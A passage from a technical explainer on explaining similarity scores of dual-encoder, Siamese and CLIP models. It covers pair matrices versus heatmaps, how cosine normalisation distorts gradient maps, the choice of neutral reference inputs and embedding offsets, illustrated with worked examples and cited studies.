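position q alone, query fixed: (1/P) Σₖ eₖ(x) yₖ(q)

Since eₖ(x) is the average of xₖ(p) over all positions, summing the first expression over every p gives the second. The first-order map is again a column total. Hamilton and colleagues want second-order explanations because two images can be similar for several independent reasons. For example, two pictures of people playing with dogs are similar because both show people and because both show dogs. A single heatmap merges these reasons into one set of bright regions.

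### Two pairs of digits with the same heatmaps

Suppose that every image shows two digits side by side, and that the encoder counts how often each digit from 0 to 9 occurs. The image (3, 7), with a 3 on the left and a 7 on the right, has an embedding with a 1 in the components for 3 and 7 and zeros elsewhere. The image (7, 3) has the same embedding. Comparing (3, 7) with each of them gives:

| Pair | Score | Heatmap for x | Heatmap for y | Rows of the pair matrix |
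|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 7) and (3, 7) | 2 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| (3, 7) and (7, 3) | 2 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) and (1, 0) |

The left digit of x matches the partner's left digit in the first pair and its right digit in the second. Despite this reversal, the score and both heatmaps are the same. Any other first-order method would also produce the same heatmap for x in both cases, because the partner's embedding is identical.

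Readers can see which digits in the images are equal, but using this to infer which digits the model matches assumes that it matches equal digits, which an explanation is supposed to establish. A dual encoder whose second network swaps the components for 3 and 7 matches every 3 with a 7. Given the same inputs as in the first row of the table, (3, 7) and (3, 7), it produces the same score of 2 and the same two heatmaps of (1, 1). Only the pair matrix, with the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), shows that this model compares the wrong digits.

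Changing the partner would also reveal the correspondence. With (3, 3) as the partner, the counting model's heatmap for (3, 7) is (2, 0) and the swapped model's is (0, 2). If we blank out all but one region of the partner, the heatmap for x becomes a single column of the pair matrix, at least for a linear encoder. Repeating this for every region recovers the whole matrix. In a deep network this is only approximate, because blanking changes which neurons are active. So first-order methods can reveal the correspondence if we apply them to many altered pairs, but the two heatmaps of the original pair are not enough.

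Eberle and colleagues built a counting encoder to compare astronomical tables in textbooks from the 15th to the 17th century. Its convolutional layers detect digits on a scanned page, later layers detect pairs of neighbouring digits, and the last layer sums the detections of each pair over the whole page. The embedding has 100 components, one for each pair from 00 to 99, and the score is a dot product. Summing makes the embedding insensitive to a number's position on the page, which is useful when two printers have laid out the same table differently. Using BiLRP, they showed that the model matched the same digit pairs at different places in two tables. Two heatmaps, one per table, could have shown that the numbers mattered, but not that the model had matched the right ones.

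### How much the totals leave open

The number of missing values is easy to count. One version of CLIP, ViT-B/32, divides an image into 7 × 7 = 49 patches, so the pair matrix for two images has 49 × 49 = 2,401 entries. The two heatmaps supply 49 row totals and 49 column totals. Both sets have the same sum, so one of these 98 numbers follows from the rest, and the heatmaps fix 97 numbers out of 2,401. In general, n patches per image leave (n − 1)² numbers undetermined:

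| Comparison | Entries in the pair matrix | Fixed by the heatmaps | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two images of 2 digits | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Two images of 49 patches | 2,401 | 97 | 2,304 |
| Two images of 196 patches | 38,416 | 391 | 38,025 |
| Image of 196 patches, caption of 30 tokens | 5,880 | 225 | 5,655 |

The proportion gets worse as the patches get smaller, because the number of totals grows with n and the number of matrix entries grows with n². These counts assume that the entries can vary freely. But a pair matrix is a sum of one outer product per embedding dimension, so an encoder with very few dimensions can produce only some of the possible matrices.

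How much this matters depends on the heatmaps. If no entry is negative, a region whose total is zero has no matches, and concentrated heatmaps can be enough to show which regions match. Suppose one region of x has 90% of its heatmap's total and one region of y has 90% of the other's. Pairs that leave out the first region contribute at most 10% of the score, and pairs that leave out the second contribute at most 10%, so the pair of these two regions contributes at least 80%. If each image has two equally bright regions, as with the digits, the same reasoning gives a lower bound of zero for every pair.

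### Matches that cancel

Negative entries remove even these guarantees. Take an invented pair matrix with a score of 9:

| | y₁ | y₂ | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 7 | −3 | 4 |
| x₂ | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Column total | 8 | 1 | 9 |

The second column totals only 1, so the heatmap for y shows y₂ as nearly irrelevant. But y₂ has a match of 4 with x₂, the second-largest entry in the matrix, and a mismatch of −3 with x₁ cancels most of it. A matrix with the rows (4, 0) and (4, 1) has the same totals, but there y₂ is only weakly related to x.

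The heatmap for x is misleading in a different way. It ranks x₂ above x₁, even though x₁ has the strongest match in the matrix (7).

These totals are correct. If the encoder is linear, covering y₂ lowers the score from 9 to 8, matching its total of 1. But this holds only when no part of x is covered. If x₁ is already covered, the score is 1 + 4 = 5, and covering y₂ lowers it by 4. A small total can mean that a region has no matches or that its matches and mismatches offset each other, and the heatmap alone doesn't show which. Negative entries are also common in the pair matrices of trained models.

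### Two published descriptions of the limit

Integrated gradients can be applied to a CLIP score without any change once the caption is fixed, and the resulting map sums to the difference between the image's score and the reference input's. Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments*, therefore go too far when they write that integrated gradients is "not applicable to dual encoders" because the similarity arises from interactions between two inputs. The derivation supports only the weaker descriptions that researchers have given of the limits of first-order methods.

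Shankar and colleagues' procedure comes close to producing a per-input heatmap. It uses 18 scenes from a 1999 eye-tracking study, in which people who heard "the boy will eat" looked at a cake before the sentence mentioned it. For each point in the sentence, they compute an image map by adding up CLIP's pair scores between the image patches and the words so far. The last map includes every word. Before normalisation, it is the integrated gradients map of the image with the caption fixed, apart from the terms for the reference inputs, which they treat as negligible.

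The earlier maps differ because a sum over "the boy will eat" covers only some of the columns, and the integrated gradients map for the full sentence cannot separate the contribution of "eat" from that of "cake". The study's main result comes from these partial sums. In all four CLIP models tested, the preference for the target object before it was mentioned was significantly stronger after a restrictive verb such as "eat" than after one such as "move", which fits several objects in the scene. Shankar and colleagues therefore had good reason to use a second-order method, although the reason they give is too strong.

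An earlier version of the claim has the same problem. Möller and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the predictions of Siamese encoders "cannot be attributed to individual features", but gradient×input attributes them completely to individual features in any ReLU encoder without biases. They also called methods such as integrated gradients "not directly applicable" to Siamese models. That claim is easier to defend, because one first has to choose which input to hold fixed.

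*Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* words this more accurately, stating that first-order methods can only attribute the overall similarity, either to the image or to the caption, and cannot assess the underlying interactions. The row and column totals are attributions of this kind, since each heatmap distributes the whole score over one input. The paper's own heatmaps start from a selection, such as a phrase in the caption, and add up only the pair contributions that involve it. Selecting the entire caption gives the first-order map of the image, up to the reference terms.

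The same paper states that first-order methods "cannot account for feature interactions", which is true only in a narrow sense. For a dot product of encoders without biases, a first-order heatmap consists entirely of interactions between the two inputs, but it cannot show which feature of the other input each interaction involves.

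## How cosine similarity and distance change the heatmap

The heatmaps so far explain a dot product, but face recognition and image retrieval systems often compare embeddings by cosine similarity or distance, which changes what a gradient heatmap means. The gradient of a cosine shows how the two embeddings differ rather than what they share, and it is zero everywhere when the two inputs are identical.

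### The gradient of a cosine

Write u for the embedding of x and v for the embedding of the partner, and let û = u/‖u‖ and v̂ = v/‖v‖ be the same vectors scaled to length 1. The cosine is c = û·v̂. A change in u affects it both through the dot product and through the length ‖u‖ in the denominator, and the quotient rule gives a term for each:

∂c/∂u = v/(‖u‖‖v‖) − (u·v)u/(‖u‖³‖v‖) = (v̂ − c·û)/‖u‖

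The v̂ term is the dot product's gradient divided by the two lengths. Subtracting c·û removes the part of v̂ that lies along u and leaves only the part at right angles to it. The cosine's gradient can therefore only turn an embedding, while the dot product's gradient can also change its length, as *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) points out.

If û = (1, 0), v̂ = (0.8, 0.6) and ‖u‖ = 1, the score is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, all of it from the first dimension. The gradient is (0.8, 0.6) − 0.8 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.6), which lies wholly in the second dimension, even though that dimension added nothing to the score. The partner has something there that x lacks, so adding it to x would bring the two closer. The gradient correctly shows how to raise the similarity, but it doesn't show where the existing 0.8 came from. Multiplying the gradient by the input solved this problem in the investor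 example, but multiplying it by û here gives (0, 0).

If both embeddings use both dimensions, a shared feature can receive a negative attribution. The embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.96, and each dimension contributes 0.48. Multiplying the cosine's gradient with respect to (3, 4) by that embedding, element by element, gives attributions of about 0.13 and −0.13. The second is negative because (3, 4) has proportionally more of that dimension than (4, 3) does, even though the dimension supplies half the similarity.

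### Blank maps and maps that sum to zero

*On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (Draganov, Vadgama et al., 2025) gives the length of this gradient as sin θ/‖u‖, where θ is the angle between the two embeddings. For a given ‖u‖, the gradient is longest when the embeddings are at right angles (cosine 0), and it shrinks as they become more alike. For an identical pair, both θ and the gradient are zero. Backpropagation multiplies this zero gradient by the encoder's derivatives, so the map is blank at every layer down to the pixels.

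Better training can't prevent gradients from vanishing, because the slope of a cosine is zero at its maximum of 1. *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks* (2025) takes gradients of the cosine between photographs of the same person. It acknowledges that cosine gradients can tend toward zero for embeddings of large magnitude, but argues that proper training mitigates this. For matching faces, training should make the gradients smaller, since it pulls embeddings of the same person towards a cosine of 1.

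Two photographs are rarely identical, so in practice the map is faint rather than blank. At a cosine of 0.99, the gradient has 14% of the length it would have at a cosine of 0. But plotting software usually stretches each map to the full colour range, so the reader sees a vivid picture of the small differences that remain.

The blank map comes from the cosine's gradient, not from the task of comparing identical images. When Eberle and colleagues compared an image with itself using a dot product, BiLRP highlighted the eyes, nose and ears. Masking also avoids the blank map, even with cosine similarity. If both embeddings are (3, 4), setting the first component of one to zero lowers the cosine from 1 to 0.8, and setting the second to zero instead lowers it to 0.6.

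Gradient×input has a further problem when the encoder is positively homogeneous. Multiplying x by a positive number t multiplies u by t and leaves the cosine unchanged. The derivative with respect to t is therefore zero, and at t = 1 this gives

Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂c/∂xᵢ = 0

The heatmap sums to zero whether the cosine similarity is 0.1 or 0.99. Ali and colleagues found nearly the same collapse in LayerNorm.

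The linear encoder from the earlier sections shows where the contributions go. Its embeddings were (−1, 4) and (5, 4), which have a cosine of 0.42:

| | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot-product heatmap with the partner, divided by both lengths | 0.53 | −0.11 | 0.42 |
| Dot-product heatmap of x with itself, scaled to the same total | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Cosine heatmap (the difference) | 0.48 | −0.48 | 0 |

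The cosine heatmap is the heatmap from comparing x with its partner minus the heatmap from comparing x with itself. In this example, the subtraction changes x₂ from faint blue to a blue as strong as the red of x₁.

Scoring pairs of features instead of single features does not help by itself. Cosine similarity does not depend on the scale of either x or y, so when Hessian×Product is applied directly to it, every row and every column of the pair matrix sums to zero.

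### Squared distance

The gradient of the squared distance ‖u − v‖² with respect to u is 2(u − v). It is also zero for identical inputs, because the distance is then at its minimum. If the embeddings have length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2c, so its heatmap is the cosine heatmap with the sign reversed and the values doubled.

Without normalisation, the squared distance contains terms that belong to one input alone:

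‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2u·v

In the squared distance ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2u·v, only the last term involves both inputs. The term ‖u‖² depends only on x, so it is the same for any y, but it still contributes to the heatmap of x. For u = (3, 4) and v = (8, 6), the squared distance is 29. With homogeneous encoders, gradient×input sums to −46 for x and 104 for y. Each heatmap summed to the whole score under a dot product, but neither sums to the squared distance here. The two totals add up to 58, twice the squared distance.

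*Visual Explanation via Similar Feature Activation for Metric Learning* (Liao, Akpudo and colleagues, 2025) reports that Zhu and colleagues' decomposition, which splits a cosine into contributions from pairs of positions, cannot explain a model that uses Euclidean distance. The expansion above suggests that the decomposition can be extended to squared distance by splitting −2u·v in the same way and reporting the two squared lengths separately. Liao and colleagues' own method weights each channel by how closely the two embeddings agree in it, and works with either measure. But its formula divides by the squared distance, so the weights are 0/0 for an identical pair.

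### What normalisation does to Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM weights each feature map by its average gradient, so the subtracted term c·û enters the weights. Zhu and colleagues analyse this using the derivative of û with respect to u. Its diagonal entry for channel i is (1 − uᵢ²/‖u‖²)/‖u‖, which is small when the channel dominates the embedding. They conclude that normalisation puts less weight on the dominant channels and scatters the heatmap.

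This argument uses only the diagonal entries, and the off-diagonal entries, −uᵢuⱼ/‖u‖³, make the problem worse. In the example with (3, 4) and (4, 3), the diagonal entry alone would give the larger component of x a positive weight, but the off-diagonal entry makes that weight negative.

*GAM* (Barkan, Caciularu and colleagues, 2021) shows why negative weights are so harmful to the heatmap. In many networks, the embedding is an average of feature maps that have passed through a ReLU, so its components are non-negative. A dot product then gives only non-negative gradients, but the cosine's gradient is the difference of two non-negative vectors, so its components can have either sign. A region that contributes to the similarity can therefore end up with a negative weighted sum, which Grad-CAM's final ReLU sets to zero. In these networks, the Grad-CAM map of a cosine sums to zero before that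 ReLU, so some positions must be negative unless the map is zero everywhere.

Barkan and colleagues tested this on 3,000 pairs of ImageNet photographs, each pair showing the same kind of object. They drew a box around the highlighted region and measured its overlap with the true box (the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together). For one ResNet, Grad-CAM's overlap was 57.3% with the dot product and 39.1% with the cosine. For a DenseNet, the drop was smaller, from 58.9% to 52.8%. Their own method sets negative gradients to zero, and its overlap on the ResNet fell by less than one point, from 57.9% to 57.1%.

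Setting negative gradients to zero improves the map's location but doesn't recover what the inputs share. In the example with (3, 4) and (4, 3), it keeps the first dimension and discards the second, although both contribute equally. An identical pair still gets a blank map. The dot product isn't safer for every method, either. Grad-CAM++, a variant that passes the score through an exponential function, reached 56.0% with the cosine on the same ResNet but failed completely with the dot product, because the dot product's large values make the exponential explode.

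### Locating birds with and without the normalisation

Zhu and colleagues ran a direct test of the normalisation on CUB, a set of more than 10,000 photographs of 200 bird species with a box marked around each bird. They trained an image retrieval model, kept the part of each heatmap above a threshold, and drew a box around the largest connected region. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box, measured in the same way, exceeded 50%. They tried seven thresholds from 0.15 to 0.7 and compared the methods at their best settings:

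| Method | Best accuracy | Best threshold | Accuracy at 0.15 | Accuracy at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on the cosine | 16.7% | 0.15 | 16.7% | 4.4% |
| Grad-CAM on the dot product | 48.3% | 0.6 | 16.8% | 47.0% |
| Decomposition with bias terms | 44.9% | 0.3 | 23.5% | 22.0% |
| Decomposition | 50.6% | 0.4 | 17.4% | 45.8% |

Removing the normalisation from the gradient raised Grad-CAM's best accuracy by almost 32 points. Replacing Grad-CAM with the decomposition added only 2.3 more, so most of the improvement came from removing the normalisation. At a threshold of 0.15, Grad-CAM was equally poor with and without normalisation, possibly because the box then covers most of the photograph.

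The decomposition with bias terms explains the score more fully because it includes what x contributes through the partner's bias, but it located birds less well than the decomposition without bias terms. A heatmap can therefore locate the bird better while explaining the score less fully.

Zhu and colleagues also collected 720 ratings from at least 40 online workers, split evenly between two comparisons. The workers saw pairs of birds of the same species with the top 2% of pixels highlighted, and judged which of two methods looked more reasonable. In the comparison with ordinary Grad-CAM, more than 60% of ratings called the decomposition clearly more reasonable. The decomposition's lead over Grad-CAM without the normalisation was smaller, at 41.1% to 25.2%. The ratings agree with the localisation test, but people can judge only whether a highlighted region looks sensible, not whether the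 model used it.

Liao and colleagues later repeated the localisation test on CUB with another retrieval model and a fixed threshold of 0.2. A method that weights channels by the cosine's gradient located 20.2% of the birds, while Zhu and colleagues' decomposition located 58.8%. The methods differ in more than the normalisation, so the comparison between the two versions of Grad-CAM is better evidence of the normalisation's effect.

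### Treating the lengths as constants

The usual fix is to divide by ‖u‖ and ‖v‖ but treat both norms as constants when differentiating. The subtracted term disappears, so the gradient becomes v̂/‖u‖ and an identical pair no longer gets a blank map. For a positively homogeneous encoder, gradient×input then sums to the cosine. In the linear example, it gives 0.53 and −0.11, the values in the first row of the table above.

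Several methods for explaining face recognition avoid the subtracted term. *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) alters a face step by step to lower its similarity to another and records which pixels change, without computing gradients for the embedding lengths. *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation* (Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi, 2024) computes a separate gradient map for each embedding component and weights it by the component's share of the cosine, minus an equal share of the decision threshold. The paper introduces this method because derivatives of the score can fluctuate or disappear during backpropagation. For well-matched faces, the cosine formula alone would make these derivatives nearly disappear.

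Huber, Luu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Explainable Face Verification based on Similarity Score Argument Backpropagation*, scale the embeddings to length 1 first, so that the cosine becomes a dot product with the partner's embedding as fixed weights. The subtracted term still returns if backpropagation passes through the scaling step. The same applies to any network that scales its own output, such as FaceNet. To prevent this, one has to tell the software to treat the length as a constant, which most libraries allow with a single "detach" command. Ali and colleagues use this command for LayerNorm, and *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that ordinary gradient×input then implements their propagation rule.

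Dividing a pair matrix by the lengths of the two embeddings would also give entries that sum to the cosine. Möller and colleagues used a dot product instead of the cosine because their reference input has an embedding of zero, which cannot be normalised. Their best adjusted model's scores had a correlation of 82.6 (out of 100) with the benchmark's similarity labels using the dot product, and 85.9 using the cosine of the same embeddings, so the divided matrix could be used to explain the more accurate score.

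Treating the embedding lengths as constant misses the effect of features that lower the cosine only by making an embedding longer. Let u = (3, 4) and v̂ = (1, 0), with a cosine of 0.6. The second component of u adds nothing to the dot product, but without it the cosine would be 1. With constant lengths it gets no attribution, whereas gradient×input on the full cosine gives it −0.38. The full gradient may therefore be more useful for explaining why a pair scored low, for example when an image contains a lot that its partner does not.

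Treating the lengths as constants also fails to show which parts of the two inputs correspond. The heatmap is then the dot-product heatmap divided by a single number, so it still consists of the row totals of a pair matrix. The two pairs of digit images from the previous section, (3, 7) with (3, 7) and (3, 7) with (7, 3), both have a cosine of 1, so the full gradient gives two blank maps. Constant lengths give (½, ½) for x in both cases, so neither method distinguishes the pairs.

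## The reference input an explanation is measured from

An attribution explains the difference between a model's output for an input and its output for a reference input, such as a black image. A pair matrix therefore sums to the full similarity score only if the reference input is neutral, meaning its similarity to every input is zero. With commonly used reference inputs, part of the score can come from one input alone or from neither, and the pair matrix leaves that part out.

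### Explaining a difference

In integrated gradients, the difference is explicit because the values sum to F(x) − F(r). The reference is a grey square in masking and a background signal in Shapley values. Janizek and colleagues observe that almost every attribution and interaction method needs a reference, including some whose papers never mention one.

If a classifier's reference isn't neutral, the heatmap leaves out only a constant. For example, if F(x) = 0.9 and F(r) = 0.1, the heatmap accounts for 0.8, and the remaining 0.1 is the same for every x. A similarity model has two references, r for x and r′ for y, and the part of the score that the pair matrix leaves out can vary with both x and y.

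### The four-term difference

Replacing r with x changes the score by s(x, y) − s(r, y) when the partner is y, and by s(x, r′) − s(r, r′) when the partner is the reference r′. The interaction between x and y is the difference between these two changes:

D = s(x, y) − s(r, y) − s(x, r′) + s(r, r′)

If the score were a sum g(x) + h(y), both changes would equal g(x) − g(r) and D would be zero. For a dot product, the four terms combine into a single product:

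D = (e(x) − e(r)) · (e(y) − e(r′))

The pair matrix of Möller and colleagues divides D among pairs of features. It uses integrated Jacobians, the averaged derivatives J̄ in the earlier formula for Mᵢⱼ. Summing that formula over the features of x turns one half into e(x) − e(r), and summing over the features of y turns the other half into e(y) − e(r′), so all the entries sum to D.

Möller and colleagues derive this from a more general formula. For any differentiable model with two inputs, D equals the integral of the mixed second derivative as x moves away from r and y from r′. With a dot product, that derivative is a sum of products in which one factor depends only on x and the other only on y, so the double integral splits into two single ones. It does not split this way for a model that processes both inputs together.

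### Where the rest of the score goes

Suppose that s(x, y) = 0.8, s(r, y) = 0.2, s(x, r′) = 0.3 and s(r, r′) = 0.1. Then D = 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, so only half of the score is interaction. The full score has four parts:

| Part of the score | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The two references | s(r, r′) | 0.1 |
| x alone | s(x, r′) − s(r, r′) | 0.2 |
| y alone | s(r, y) − s(r, r′) | 0.1 |
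| Interaction | D | 0.4 |
| Total | s(x, y) | 0.8 |

The part for x alone is what x adds to the score when the other input is blank. It belongs to individual features of x, not to any pair of features.

The score of the ReLU encoder with a bias, from the earlier sections, splits the same way. Its constant term of 1 is the similarity of two blank inputs, which have the embedding (0, 1) because of the bias.

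In a Siamese network, a reference r can have zero similarity with every input only if its embedding is the zero vector, because its similarity with itself is s(r, r) = ‖e(r)‖². Each input also needs a neutral reference. If r′ has a zero embedding but r does not, D is s(x, y) − s(r, y), which would be 0.6 in the example.

### Reference inputs used in practice

The Taylor expansion behind Hessian×Product uses a reference input near zero. A ReLU network without biases maps a zero input to a zero embedding, which makes zero an exactly neutral reference, but this generally isn't true of networks with biases. Many image models subtract an average colour from every pixel first, so a zero input represents that colour rather than black.

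For text, Möller and colleagues use a sequence of padding tokens as long as the input. Padding tokens are the filler that brings texts to a common length. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* uses padding tokens for the caption and a black image for the picture. When the paper reimplements a masking method for comparison, it fills the hidden patches with the image's mean instead. Whether these inputs are neutral depends on their embeddings, even though they look uninformative to people.

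The same paper shows that its method reduces to Hessian×Product when the references are zero and the integration uses a single step, taken at the input. It calls one step the worst possible approximation to the integrated Jacobians. That may well be true for CLIP, but in a ReLU network without biases the Jacobian is constant along the line from zero to the input, so one step gives the exact result.

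### Why cosine similarity has no neutral reference

The cosine similarity between a zero embedding and any other embedding is undefined, because the formula gives 0/0. Taking a limit doesn't solve this, because the result depends on the direction from which the embedding approaches zero. For example, the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 0.96, and shrinking the first to (0.003, 0.004) leaves the cosine unchanged, but shrinking an embedding that points in a different direction can give a different value.

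The expansion near zero also fails for this reason. In a ReLU network without biases, the dot-product score of the starting point (εx, εy) vanishes as ε shrinks, but its cosine score stays equal to that of (x, y). The starting point then accounts for the whole score, so the difference left to explain is zero.

In a Siamese network, no input with a non-zero embedding can have a cosine of zero with everything, because its cosine with itself is 1. In a dual encoder, the two references are different inputs, so s(r, r′) can be zero. But for r to have a cosine of zero with every possible partner, its embedding would still need to be orthogonal to all of theirs.

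### Forcing a neutral reference

Möller and colleagues make the reference neutral by subtracting its embedding from all the others. If e′ is the original encoder, the new one is

e(x) = e′(x) − e′(r)

so e(r) = 0. They also replace the cosine with a dot product. The new score is then the four-term difference of the original embeddings' dot product, so a pair that used to score 0.8 may now score 0.4.

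The shift can also change rankings. For a fixed query x, the new score of a candidate y is the old one minus s(r, y), apart from a constant if all candidates share the same reference. Candidates that resemble the padding tokens therefore lose more than the others. To make the new scores useful, Möller and colleagues fine-tuned each network for five epochs on a benchmark of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. They measured the Spearman correlation (times 100) between scores and ratings, which compares the two rankings:

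| Starting network | Standard, cosine | Adjusted, cosine | Adjusted, dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-MPNet | 87.6 | 85.9 | 82.6 |
| S-distilRoBERTa | 86.3 | 85.7 | 80.7 |
| MPNet | 86.3 | 85.1 | 80.4 |
| distilRoBERTa | 84.6 | 80.4 | 73.4 |
| RoBERTa | 86.1 | 77.7 | 68.8 |

The best model lost 1.7 points, a loss that Möller and colleagues call modest. This loss is measured by comparing cosines, but the pair matrix sums to the dot product, which scores 5 points below the standard model's cosine. Dividing the matrix by the lengths of the two embeddings, as described in the previous section, would bring the loss back to 1.7 points. The loss also depends on the starting network. The top two had already learned to embed sentences and lost at most 1.7 points by cosine, while RoBERTa, which had only been trained as a language model, lost 8.4.

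With a neutral reference, any gap between the matrix total and the score comes from approximating the integral with a finite number of steps. When Möller and colleagues attributed the adjusted S-MPNet's score to the tokens' representations at the ninth layer, this gap averaged 0.005 with 50 steps. The explanation is nearly exact, but it explains the fine-tuned model, not the original that someone may already be using.

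### The approximation for unmodified models

*Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* leaves the model unchanged. It computes the same kind of pair matrix, which sums to D, and assumes that the three terms containing a reference are close to zero, so that D is close to the score. The error of this approximation, apart from the integration error, is

s(x, y) − D = s(r, y) + s(x, r′) − s(r, r′)

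which is 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.4 in the example.

Opitz and colleagues report that the approximate attributions for text encoders correlate "sufficiently" with the exact ones. A correlation can show that both versions highlight the same pairs of words, but it does not measure this error, because it would stay the same if every approximate entry were halved. Measuring the error takes only the embeddings of the two references and three dot products. Anyone who publishes a pair matrix for an unmodified model could print the three values next to it.

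The assumption has some indirect support for images and captions. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports that the cosine between CLIP's image and text embeddings averages around zero on MSCOCO, a collection of captioned photographs. If a black image behaves like an average photograph, its similarity to a caption should also be small. But the average can be zero even when the values for individual captions are positive or negative, and a black image is very different from an average photograph.

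The assumption is much weaker for two images, because the same source gives an average cosine of about 0.3 between inputs of the same type. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* also applies its method to pairs of images, where the same black image can serve as the reference for both. In that case, if the encoder scales embeddings to length 1, s(r, r′) is exactly 1. If two photographs have a cosine of 0.5 and each has a cosine of 0.3 with the black image, the pair matrix sums to 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 1 = 0.9, almost twice the score of 0.5 it is meant to explain.

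### Embeddings that share a direction

Unrelated inputs often have a similarity above zero. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared all pairs among 5,000 embeddings from each of three trained networks. The average cosine was 0.56 for an image classifier, 0.47 for CLIP's image network and 0.51 for its text network. Even the least similar pair in each network had a positive cosine. The embeddings therefore lie in a narrow cone rather than all around the origin.

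Liang and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.99 in an image network with random weights, so training is not the only cause of the cone. They also found a cone when the inputs were random noise, so meaningless inputs do not scatter a network's embeddings around zero. They proved that random layers with ReLUs tend to increase the cosine between two inputs, so the cone narrows with depth. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024) traces CLIP's cone to an offset. Before they are scaled to length 1, the embeddings of each type of input form an ellipsoid centred away from the origin.

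The average embedding μ shows how large the offset is. If the embeddings have length 1, the average cosine of two inputs drawn independently is μ·μ = ‖μ‖². Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, estimated μ for 38 text encoders from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences. Four of them show the range:

| Encoder | Length of μ | Average cosine of two random sentences |
|---|---|---|
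| e5-small | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| snowflake-arctic-embed-m | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

Ren and colleagues deliberately added encoders with a long μ, so the sample overstates how common large offsets are. The offset is fairly stable within one encoder. In a multilingual model, for example, μ had a length of 0.849 on English sentences and 0.843 on sentences from ten languages, and it pointed in nearly the same direction for both.

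A shared direction makes even a perfectly neutral reference questionable. With e5-small, two unrelated sentences score about 0.74. Measured from a zero embedding, the pair matrix has to distribute all of this over pairs of words, although the sentences have no particular content in common. Measured from μ, the interaction is

(e(x) − μ) · (e(y) − μ)

which averages zero for unrelated pairs. A pair that scores 0.9 then has an interaction of roughly 0.9 − 0.74 − 0.74 + 0.74 = 0.16. A zero embedding suits the question of why the score is 0.9 rather than 0, and μ suits the question of why it is 0.9 rather than the 0.74 of a random pair. Users of a search engine probably want to know the latter.

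No single input needs to have the embedding μ. When no natural reference exists, Janizek and colleagues average their attributions over many references from the training data. Averaging the pair matrix this way, with r and r′ drawn independently, gives a total of exactly (e(x) − μ) · (e(y) − μ).

Using μ may also avoid the need for fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues subtracted μ from the embeddings of five encoders, scaled the results back to length 1 and retested them without further training. The average benchmark score rose by 0.03 to 0.59 percentage points. They did not test explanations, and they used a different benchmark from Möller and colleagues, so the effects on performance are not directly comparable. Still, subtracting the average embedding seems to do little harm to the model's performance.

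### Heatmaps and row totals no longer agree

The row totals of the pair matrix equal the integrated gradients heatmap of x with partner y only if the heatmap of x with the blank partner r′ is zero everywhere. In the example, the heatmap of x sums to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 with partner y and to 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 with partner r′, so the row totals sum to 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The heatmap of y with partner x sums to 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the heatmaps of x and y no longer have the same total.

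The difference can change which feature looks most important. Suppose that x has two features with these values:

| | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap with partner y | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| Heatmap with blank partner r′ | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.2 |
| Row totals of the pair matrix | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.4 |

The heatmap ranks x₁ first, but more than half of x₁'s value would remain if the partner were blank. This happens when a feature moves x along the shared direction, which makes x more similar to almost any partner. The row totals remove that contribution and rank x₂ first.

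In this case the heatmap contains something that the pair matrix lacks, so the matrix cannot fully replace it. A full account of the score consists of the constant s(r, r′), a heatmap of each input with a blank partner, and the pair matrix. These sum to the score for any differentiable encoder without fine-tuning, apart from the integration error. The same holds for cosine similarity if we treat scaling to length 1 as the encoder's last step and no embedding along the path is zero. The two heatmaps need no further derivatives because they reuse the matrix's integrated Jacobians, multiplied by the embeddings of the references.

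## Heatmaps for Siamese and metric-learning networks, and the matches they miss

Most heatmaps designed for Siamese and metric-learning networks use the other input only through its embedding, and some don't use it at all. When researchers split the same similarity scores over pairs of regions, they found matches the heatmaps didn't show, such as a pair of red shoes matched with a purse. The heatmaps still carry some information about which regions correspond. In a test on street and aerial photographs, they did several times better than guessing.

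### Splitting the score over one image

A convolutional network usually ends in a grid of positions, each holding a vector of feature values, and a pooling step turns the grid into one embedding. Stylianou, Souvenir and Pless (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Similarity Networks*, use this structure to split a cosine similarity over the positions of one image. Write a(p) for the vector at position p of x, and P for the number of positions. With average pooling, the embedding of x is u = (1/P) Σₚ a(p), so position p contributes

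a(p)·v / (P ‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where v is the partner's embedding. The contributions sum to the cosine. Because the formula takes no derivatives, it avoids the blank maps that a cosine's gradient gives for identical inputs.

Suppose x has two positions with vectors (4, 0) and (2, 8), which average to (3, 4), and the partner's embedding is (4, 3). The two positions contribute 16/50 = 0.32 and 32/50 = 0.64, which sum to the cosine similarity, 0.96.

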